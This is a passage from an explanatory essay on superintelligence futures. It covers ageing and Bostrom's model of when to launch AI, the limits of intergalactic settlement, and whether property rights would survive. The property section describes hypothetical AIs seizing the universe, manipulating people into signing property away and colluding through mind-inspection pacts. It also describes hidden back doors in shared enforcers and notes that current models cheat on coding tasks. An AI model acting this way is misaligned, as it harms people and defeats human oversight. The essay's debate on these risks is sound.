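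*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, a 2025 study that follows people by year of birth, also finds a slowdown. For people born between 1900 and 1938 in the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. The study predicts that this gain will be 37 to 52 per cent smaller for those born between 1939 and 2000. More than half of the slowdown comes from trends below the age of five, where few deaths are left to prevent. Even if death rates improved twice as much as expected, the gain would rise only to 0.32 years per birth year.

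Curing diseases adds so little because the risk of death rises so quickly with age. If the yearly risk doubles every eight years, a medical advance that halved it at every age would delay death by about eight years. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 this way would require cutting the risk at every age more than 400-fold. Slowing the rise, which means treating ageing, would be far more effective.

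The trend therefore counts against the idea that ordinary medicine will bring very long lives. It also counts against Amodei's "on trend" argument, since a century of progress at the recent pace would add only about 22 years. It is much weaker evidence about treatments for ageing, because hardly anyone in the data received one. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks people could break it by slowing ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) argues much the same in reply to his paper. It agrees that the old approach has given marginal results and places its hopes in an industry that tries to treat the causes of ageing.

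Past stalls have also ended unexpectedly. In the 1960s, many people believed that death rates could not fall much further because medicine had nearly wiped out infectious disease in rich countries. Prevention and treatment of heart disease then improved greatly. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) argues from this history that another such change is plausible, perhaps in cancer or dementia. The precedent supports hope for several more years of life, but better heart treatment did not stop people ageing.

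AI has achieved much less against ageing itself, and the case for AI ending ageing rests on what future systems might do. The success Amodei cites is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It helps researchers find drugs but is not itself a treatment. In 2024, Fight Aging! conceded that no therapy aimed at ageing had reached patients on any wide scale, and the demographer Mark Hayward said of a possible breakthrough, in ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*, "we don't have that now". Early in 2026, Bostrom still treated effective anti-ageing therapy as hypothetical. By late 2026, too little time had passed for anyone to show that a drug designed by AI in the 2020s adds decades to human life.

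### Counting the deaths during delay

If superintelligence could end ageing, more people would die if it were delayed. Bostrom made a similar argument about ageing research in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). In the fable, a dragon representing ageing eats thousands of people every day, and most of the kingdom comes to accept this as natural. Engineers eventually kill the dragon with a missile, and the king regrets that they did not start sooner.

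In his 2026 paper, Bostrom applies this idea to AI. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they have an average of 1,400, unless it kills everyone at once. If the chance of that is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. This figure depends on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

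People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom supposes that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. To maximise expected years of life, people should launch when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent, which gives an average of 40 more years of life, and *m*₁ at 0.07 per cent. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die waiting for a launch that would have gone well.

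The waiting times below come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. Two columns use a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so a year of life counts for less the further in the future it is.

| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Risk falls 10% a year | Same, with discounting | Risk falls 1% a year | Same, with discounting |
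|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | No wait |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | No wait | 29.1 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

When safety work is slow, launching is better in the model without discounting even at a 50 per cent risk, because waiting does so little to reduce the risk. Discounting reverses that result. At 3 per cent a year, a 1,400-year life counts for only about 1.8 times as much as a 40-year one, and the break-even risk in the simple choice drops from 97 to about 44 per cent. The waits get shorter when Bostrom also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. They lengthen again when he assumes that people value each extra year less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and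 dying immediately.

Bostrom's more complex models separate the time before AGI exists from a pause before its release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In many of these cases it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If tests can reveal danger, the length of the pause should depend on their results. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret military projects to a temporary ban that never ends, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

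The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Someone who thinks people have had a full life by about 70 would favour a later one, since the young could lose their normal span and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it.

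### What a delay would really cost

The paper drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he turns 65.

One weakness is the assumption that 2.5 per cent of people die each year because people have an average of 40 years left. Most of those deaths come towards the end of the 40 years, and Bostrom's own figure of 62 million deaths a year is just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that rate in his formula, and the risk again falling by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk reaches about 6 per cent instead of 19. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. The argument that delay leads to deaths still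 holds, but the case for hurrying is much weaker.

The choice to count only people now alive matters even more. Deaths from old age are a terrible loss to those who die, but an AI catastrophe might prevent all future generations from existing. For someone who gives those generations full weight, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1 per cent a year, then under the same formula it would be best to launch once the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, that would take about 29 years. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, and cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

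Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. This makes Bostrom's result worrying in practice, because a few ageing executives and politicians might decide for everyone. Counting only the living is different from being selfish, though, and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Many living people also want their children to outlive them and the world to continue, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

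Plan A could avoid much of the conflict. The genius-level AIs that do research during its pause are close to what Amodei means by powerful AI. If he is right about biology, they could end ageing without superintelligence, and people could then wait much longer for it.

Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a 10-year delay does now. In one version of his model, where AGI already exists and starts with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 6.3 years. If death rates immediately fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

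That doubt also applies to Plan A's timetable. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during the plan's ten-year delay. An earlier superintelligence could have saved only some of them, and only if it was aligned and its medicine worked almost immediately. The genius-level AIs would have about five years, which is probably too short to show that a drug slows ageing in humans. Alexander would allow a delay until 2100, which makes it more likely that ageing ends before superintelligence arrives. But most people who are middle-aged today would then need a treatment many decades before superintelligence.

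## How much of space could be settled, and how fast?

A fifty-year delay could decide whether someone middle-aged today ever benefits from a treatment for ageing, but it would hardly change how much of the universe people could eventually settle. Most estimates of that amount go back to two papers from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. One describes how machines could reach other galaxies, and the other works out how far anything can ever travel.

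### From Mercury to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know why nobody has seen any aliens. This is more puzzling the easier it is to spread through the universe, so Armstrong and Sandberg tried to show that even people could do it. Their designs use devices that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

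The plan starts on Mercury, where robots set up one square kilometre of solar panels. They use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space. Factories there turn half of it into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On those figures, the first square kilometre would lift enough material in five years to build more than 600 others. About six rounds would surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of its light. The mining would use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

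The swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and robot arms. A rocket that both sped up and braked would need an enormous amount of fuel, so a fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils, brings the probes to full speed. They fly straight to their target galaxies without stopping at stars, because coasting through empty space takes time but no fuel. On arrival, a probe brakes, lands on an asteroid or planet and makes copies of itself. The copies build another Dyson swarm and launch probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach nearly every star.

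Armstrong and Sandberg work out four versions, which differ in how the probes brake.

| Braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Energy needed, in joules | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
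| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

The last version relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes down, which only works for very distant galaxies. The times assume that the launcher wastes half of the power it receives. The "six hours" in the title is the time the swarm needs to collect the energy for the fusion version, while the journeys take millions or billions of years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts. At that rate, people would need about 3.6 billion years to use as much energy as the fusion launch.

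### Steps that nobody has demonstrated

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that humans cannot yet build self-copying machines, carry out engineering on the scale of planets, or make spacecraft that approach the speed of light.

Every stage of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on machines that can copy themselves. Their best evidence that this is possible is that a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil and air that already suit it, whereas a probe would have to make everything it needs, including its computers, out of an asteroid. The plan could also work with a much larger machine, and they consider one that weighs 500 tonnes, based on a 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself. The swarm would then have to collect energy for 750 to 11,400 years, depending on the version, which is still far less time than the journey would take.

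The plan is much more sensitive to engine efficiency. A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so its mass grows exponentially as the engine becomes less efficient. Stopping a 30-gram machine from half the speed of light takes a fission rocket of about 31 tonnes if the engine extracts 90 per cent of the energy in its fuel. At half that efficiency, the rocket would need to be about 300 times as heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg call fission their least conservative assumption. They also leave out some technologies that could help, such as a magnetic sail that would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

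Dust is another danger. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes would have to set out towards each of the most distant galaxies for one to survive, which they round up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much, the same formula would require more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would then be difficult. Slower probes or better shields might help, but nobody has tested a shield at such speeds.

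The lack of any sign of other civilisations, which prompted the paper, is also some evidence against the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. None seem to have arrived, perhaps because some step in the plan is impossible. But the evidence is weak, because intelligent life may instead be extremely rare, or other civilisations may not have wanted to expand.

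Superintelligence might supply the missing designs, but building things would still take time. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg points out that a clever customer doesn't make a cargo ship sail faster. Waste heat also limits growth on Earth. If people used a hundred times as much energy as now, the heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. Industry could move into orbit, but cooling is harder there because heat can only escape as radiation. Scenarios in which space settlement begins in 2030 or 2040 can therefore describe only the first steps. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, robots that began dismantling Mercury in 2040 would finish in 2071.

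### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Groups of galaxies held together by gravity stay the same size, but the space between them is expanding faster and faster. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion will approach a rate at which the distances between groups double every 12 billion years.

Ord explains what this means for a traveller by measuring distances on a map of the universe as it is today. If *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe at time *t* compared with its size now, light moves across this map at *c*/*a*(*t*), where *c* is the speed of light. Once distances are doubling every 12 billion years, light covers half as much of the map in each such period as in the one before. A half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on, never adds up to more than one, and for the same reason light that leaves Earth now will never get past a distance of 16.5 billion light years on the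 map.

The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the limit in the same place and notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond it. People can see them only as they were long ago. According to Ord, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies visible today could ever be reached.

A craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can get only a tenth as far as light, and so reach a thousandth of the volume. Anyone who wants to return, or even to send a message home, can go only half as far as someone who doesn't. Settlers could send something back to Earth from only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts within the limit.

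Ord calculates that even at light speed, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies and about 100 billion to reach 99 per cent of them. Many stars would still be shining by then. But people who did not age, and lived for 1,400 years on average, would die long before a probe reached Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Those who launch the probes will never learn what they found unless people can also survive accidents for millions of years.

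All these figures depend on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord uses the standard cosmological model, in which its density never changes. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Ord says measurements are consistent with the standard model but do not rule out the alternatives.

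### How many galaxies is that per person?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower figure than Ord's. It argues that AI systems may let humanity live comfortably but keep almost all of the universe for themselves, and it puts the loss at about 4 billion galaxies, citing Armstrong and Sandberg.

Part of the gap comes from which galaxies are counted. Armstrong and Sandberg start from the estimate in *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues, 2005) of 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. Ord includes fainter ones and gets 400 billion. Another part comes from distance. Ord's limit is for travel at the speed of light, whereas the probes in *Eternity in six hours* start at 99 per cent of that speed and slow down as space expands. They get about 13.3 billion light years away, so they can reach only about half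 as much space. The two papers also use slightly different measurements of the expansion. Together these differences make Ord's figure a little over four times as high, before he rounds it up from 17.5 to 20 billion.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, Ord's count comes to 2.4 galaxies per person and the lower count to about half a galaxy. In the slower versions of the plan, fusion rockets would leave one galaxy for every 11 people, and fission rockets one for every 70.

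The number of stars may be a better measure than the number of galaxies, because faint galaxies contain few stars. Gott and colleagues estimate that radio signals from Earth could eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, while Ord's range goes up to 10²³. Gott's estimate works out to roughly 240 billion stars per person, about as many as in the Milky Way. On either estimate, an average share would be far larger than anything a person could use today. Who could own or police it is a separate question, and anyone who stayed on Earth could never receive anything from most of these galaxies.

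### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many potential human lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, and assumed that each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people. About 10¹⁴ potential lives would then be lost for each second of delay. If computers could run human minds, he estimated, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

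Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the delays that people can influence, which last years or decades, would lose only a small part of the future, while a catastrophe that prevents settlement would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

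Ord's later figures make the case for patience even stronger. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, only one part in 5 billion of the total. The loss would be 0.02 per cent after a million years, 1 per cent after 50 million and 20 per cent after a billion. Waiting fifty years would put about 150 galaxies out of 20 billion beyond reach, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one in 100 million. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) therefore rejects a "desperate rush" into space.

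Stars also burn fuel while people wait, but this may not matter much either. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Matter that falls into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so a civilisation that learned to use black holes could still get far more energy than it had lost as starlight.

The loss of receding galaxies barely matters compared with the other dangers of waiting. Even a 0.1 per cent yearly risk that something else destroys civilisation would be five million times larger than the share of galaxies lost each year. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use that phrase today usually mean the loss from failing to expand, or from expanding badly, rather than from delay.

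Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing counts only people who are already alive, so a delay of a few decades matters much more in it. He had recognised in 2003 that anyone who gives no weight to lives that might never begin has more reason to hurry.

### Does the universe need more people?

The 2003 argument is addressed to utilitarians who add up the happiness in all lives, including those of people who do not exist yet. Physics supports only the first step, that an enormous number of lives is possible. The argument also requires that those lives would be good, that adding good lives would make the world better, and that someone therefore ought to bring them about.

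Many people reject the idea that adding good lives makes the world better. Someone who is never born misses nothing, and a couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged the happy person that child might have become. But most people also think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly. If misery counts as a reason against creating someone, it is hard to explain why happiness should not count in favour.

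The view that only harm to particular people matters faces another difficulty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A reckless energy policy that made life much poorer two centuries from now still seems wrong, even though it would not have made the people alive then worse off, because without it they would not exist.

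Parfit also showed that if we judge populations by their total happiness, then for any population of very happy people, there is a better, larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. By this reasoning, 20 billion galaxies of dreary lives could be better than one galaxy of wonderful ones. Some philosophers try to avoid this by giving less value to each additional life. On such a view, once there was a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way, settling other galaxies might add little value.

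Even if more happy lives would make the world better, few people believe they have a duty to create as many as they can. Parents who stop at two children are not usually thought selfish. A duty to fill the universe therefore requires much stronger moral assumptions than the view that humanity should survive. People can want humanity to continue because they love their children, or because they hope others will carry on their work, without thinking that every star should be settled. They would still have a reason to put safety first, as Bostrom recommends, because extinction would end what they care about and a delay in settling space would not.

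### Human settlers

The most detailed objections to settling space concern settlement by people. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that most of the arguments for settlement are wrong. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they expect the practical problems to take centuries to solve. Jeff Foust, reviewing the book in The Space Review, mentions radiation, weak gravity, life support, psychology and unsettled questions of law.

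The Weinersmiths worry most about human reproduction. In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Zach Weinersmith says that nobody knows how it would work in space and that it would be grossly unethical to begin without finding out. Superintelligence might help with the research, but it could not make a child grow up faster. Showing that childhood in weak gravity is safe would take decades, as would showing that a drug against ageing works.

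Settlers would also need a sealed environment that recycled their air, water and food. The most ambitious attempt so far was Biosphere 2, a closed building in Arizona where eight people lived for two years. Next Big Idea Club's *Answers to Every Question You've Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, which summarises the Weinersmiths' book, reports that the occupants were starving by the end, needed extra oxygen and had split into two hostile groups. Elon Musk wants a million people on Mars within about 25 to 35 years, and the Weinersmiths think this would probably require a greenhouse the size of Singapore. That may be too small, since at Biosphere 2's area per person the greenhouse would have to be about twice that size.

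Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, is equally sceptical in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Mars would make a poor refuge because of its radiation, thin air and poisonous dust. He adds that Earth would be a better place to live even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Supporters of settlement mostly accept that the problems are hard. *Critique of A City on Mars*, published by the National Space Society, says these problems are a reason to start early and mocks the idea of waiting for more powerful technology. In the hopeful AI scenarios, however, superintelligence comes before settlement, and machines could build and test the habitats before anyone moved in.

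Machines need no food, air or childhood, so most of these objections do not apply to the plan in *Eternity in six hours*. The difficulty of building a closed system still applies in another form, because a self-copying probe has to make everything it needs from local rock, much as a colony has to recycle everything its people need. No one has achieved either. The machines would also have to work after millions of years in space, which Ord considers a very impressive feat of engineering. Disputes over law and territory could arise whether the settlers were people or machines.

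Sending people would take far more energy than sending machines. Armstrong and Sandberg briefly consider a self-copying spaceship carrying human couples, but they reject it because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and create many social problems. With a 5,000-tonne payload, the six hours needed to power the fusion version would become about 114,000 years. If mind uploading worked, people might instead travel as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond could in theory store brain scans of the whole British population. Without uploading, machines would have to raise children at the destination, which would again raise the questions about human reproduction in space.

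The case that machines could settle distant galaxies is therefore stronger than the case that humans could live there. Within the solar system, people have much more time than Musk's schedule allows. If learning to raise healthy children away from Earth took three centuries, about 900 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies would pass out of reach in the meantime.

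## Would existing property rights survive superintelligence?

Some people in the technology industry think today's investments will determine who owns the billions of galaxies that machines might settle. They expect shareholders in OpenAI and its rivals to be able to buy moons and galaxies one day, and they worry that people without shares might live on a basic income and own no more than a continent or a planet. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen attacked this view as a failure of imagination. His targets included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and perhaps Scott Alexander.

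Alexander treats the idea partly as a joke. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he reassures well-off readers who fear that a few oligarchs will leave them behind. He writes that Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so the worst these readers can expect is a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He calls futures ruled by oligarchs "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty for everyone. But he also wrote Lermen a serious reply, defending the survival of property as one scenario among many.

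### Lermen's case against surviving property

Lermen points out that people need very particular conditions to survive, and he finds it hard to imagine any coherent set of goals that would lead a superintelligence to maintain them. Property needs even more, because it also depends on governments keeping records of who owns what and on other people respecting those records, which they often fail to do already.

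Property records are backed by force, and an owner keeps his property only while he, his state or some other organisation can defend it. The Spanish could take the Aztecs' gold because the Aztecs could not defend it. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any state, and so would a person who controlled one. Lermen asks whether a chief executive who had made an AI loyal only to himself would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him.

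He then compares the AI's options. It could keep the universe and use it as it liked, or hand it to people, obey their orders and perhaps be replaced by a newer model. An AI that respected the letter of the law could still persuade people to sign their property away. Several AIs might respect one another's property, much as countries observe treaties because war would be worse, but they would have no reason to include people in the agreement.

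His last argument is that even if AI development goes well, an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it appeared, so investors who expect a reward for speeding AI up might get nothing.

Most of these arguments concern an AI that does not do what people want. Investors can answer that they are planning for a future in which alignment works, since nobody plans for one in which everyone is dead. Only the arguments about the chief executive and the benevolent AI apply to that future. A third possibility is that the AI might obey a set of published rules rather than one man or its own idea of the good.

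### An AI that follows published rules

Alexander's reply to Lermen addresses this third possibility. He agrees that a misaligned AI would leave people with nothing. He also accepts that an AI aligned with morality itself might redistribute all wealth, but says that building one would be very hard and that companies have no reason to try. Companies now write a specification, a document that describes how the AI should behave (OpenAI publishes its own), and train the AI to follow it.

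Alexander expects future versions of an AI's instructions to require it to serve its users well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to a corporate board. He expects government officials to join that board once they understand the stakes. A good remote worker would get roughly the same instructions. He thinks there will be little time between AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence, so the first superintelligence would probably have similar instructions.

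Today's institutions would then survive. The AIs would obey the law, including property law, and politicians would ask them how to reach the far future safely and get excellent advice. Company leaders and politicians are mostly rich and would want to keep the social order that made them so. Anyone who wanted to overthrow it would face the usual difficulties of a revolution, with much less time.

One objection is that AI models do not reliably follow their specifications; for example, they cheat on programming tasks. Alexander replies that he never called them fully aligned. He claims that if people survive, it may be because someone has made the present method work, in which case the AI would do what its specification says. His argument therefore depends on solving the problem that worries Lermen most.

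Lermen also doubts that the document would protect anyone's property. OpenAI wrote it for a chatbot and included an instruction not to enforce laws. An AI could follow that instruction and never steal, yet do nothing to stop someone else from stealing. Owners would still need courts and police, and those would need AIs with different instructions.

Another objection is that a few people could rewrite the rules. Alexander thinks this would be harder than it sounds. Suppose Sam Altman wanted OpenAI's models to obey only him. He would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, since a mistake could destroy the world. They would then have to spend months changing every important model without anyone noticing or going to the government. OpenAI would also need such a large lead that no other company or country could stop it. Altman would have to keep the secret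 for years if he moved early, and the government would be watching him if he waited. Alexander compares the plot to a hospital director getting the staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes.

Other participants in the debate think he underestimates ambitious people. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by giving his supporters important posts, and no single appointment looked like a coup. Someone could take control of an AI's specification in a similar way. If the AI obeyed the latest version that carried the company's digital signature, whoever held the signing key could publish a new version at the last moment. A whole company could also agree to put its own interests first and lie about it.

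Alexander's best evidence is that several of Altman's alignment teams criticised him, resigned and founded competitors. That shows how hard it is to keep alignment researchers loyal. But those who resign can no longer object from inside the company, and their replacements may be easier to manage.

Even without a coup, the people who controlled the AI would not be the same people who owned shares. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee holds the real power while investors keep their gains. One of Alexander's critics thought the committee looked like a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders, as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians. Alexander answered that Altman could not take control alone and would need the government and business leaders who make up the committee, some of whom might be among OpenAI's largest shareholders. With that much of the existing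 system involved, money might survive for the same reasons people keep it now.

This gives the committee a reason to look after the shareholders who sit on it, but not an outside shareholder such as a dentist with ten shares, who has no influence over an AI's goals while a superintelligence is being built. The committee might still divide the gains by shareholding, because the shareholder register offers a ready-made rule and would save its members from quarrelling. But dividing the gains equally among the members would be just as simple and would suit most of them better. One participant who defended the shareholder rule as conceivable put its chance at only 1 or 2 per cent.

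Whether Alexander or his critics are right therefore depends on whom the AI obeys. Existing property rights have a fair chance of surviving if it obeys the law and a process that many people can inspect, but if it obeys a small committee, shareholders depend on the committee's goodwill.

### Would AIs protect property for their own sake?

Alexander's argument holds only if AI is obedient. The economist Robin Hanson argued in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009) that people should care less about whether machines share their values than about whether machines and people keep the peace under the same law. Guive Assadi develops a similar idea in *The case for AI property rights*. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

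Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should be able to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own property such as land and shares. He does not think this makes sense for the models of early 2026. An AI with savings would have something to lose if it rebelled. Even one that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, which might yield more of them than a risky war.

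Assadi's main argument is about precedent. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide that wealth, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear being next, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing.

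He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took grain from the peasants. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of this, but few historians would deny that it did harm.

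Assadi thinks the same fear would protect people even after they stopped doing useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. Filan doubts it. Alaskans produce things that other Americans want, and other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. AIs that did all the work could adopt a rule that only the useless lose their property, and none of the AIs would be at risk under it.

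Assadi replies that newer models will eventually make every AI useless, leaving it in the same position as people, with savings but nothing to sell. A rule that lets the strong rob the useless would therefore threaten an AI's own future. Even an AI that felt secure might hesitate to rob people, because weaker AIs might then stop working for it or demand higher pay.

Filan raises two difficulties. An AI might be able to upgrade itself and so never become obsolete. AIs also have more to gain from theft than people do, because a strong AI could run copies of itself on stolen computers, while Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi suggests that people could be upgraded too, and that weaker AIs under threat could wreck their computers before anyone took them. Both answers are guesses. The fear of precedent can protect property only if there are many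 AIs, none of them can win alone, and most expect others to overtake them and care about what happens to them afterwards.

### Could AIs agree to leave people out?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument from precedent. They see no good reason to count on many AIs existing. One might gain a decisive lead, or several might merge or build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. They call it hard to judge whether there will be many, which is enough to make a plan that depends on many AIs unsafe.

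Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if there were many AIs, the AIs could respect one another's property and still take everything that belonged to people. They compare this to a farmer who takes eggs from his hen but doesn't steal from his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board of options. They think it is easy to predict that the mice would not stay in charge, even though nobody could say when or how the people of the city would take over.

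The comparison with animals is incomplete because people have never made contracts with animals, whereas AIs in Assadi's proposal would have spent years working, trading and going to court alongside people. An AI that broke its contracts with people would show other AIs that it breaks contracts. Assadi also observes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far more capable than he is. But Amazon doesn't control the police, and AIs that did all the work might.

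Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could decide whom to trust without guessing from past behaviour. They might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could check their honesty, or build a third AI that both sides trusted to enforce an agreement. People could not take part in such agreements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The two superintelligences in *AI 2027* strike a bargain of this kind, and people benefit only because one of the AIs is aligned.

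Assadi expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, but not perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so reading another AI's code may not reveal what it will do. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and a weaker AI might lack the skill to find it. Coordination might also fail because the two sides hide their strength from each other. These obstacles make perfect cooperation harder, but AIs might not need it to rob people. People have often banded together against a weaker group without being able to read each other's minds.

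Assadi looks at historical encounters between unequal societies. The Mongols and the conquistadors did not take everything from the peoples they conquered, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. The closest case to total confiscation he finds is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the Tasmanians had lived in isolation for about 12,000 years and had no authorities with whom the settlers could negotiate. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful, separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and much safer if AIs of many kinds joined mixed organisations one by one.

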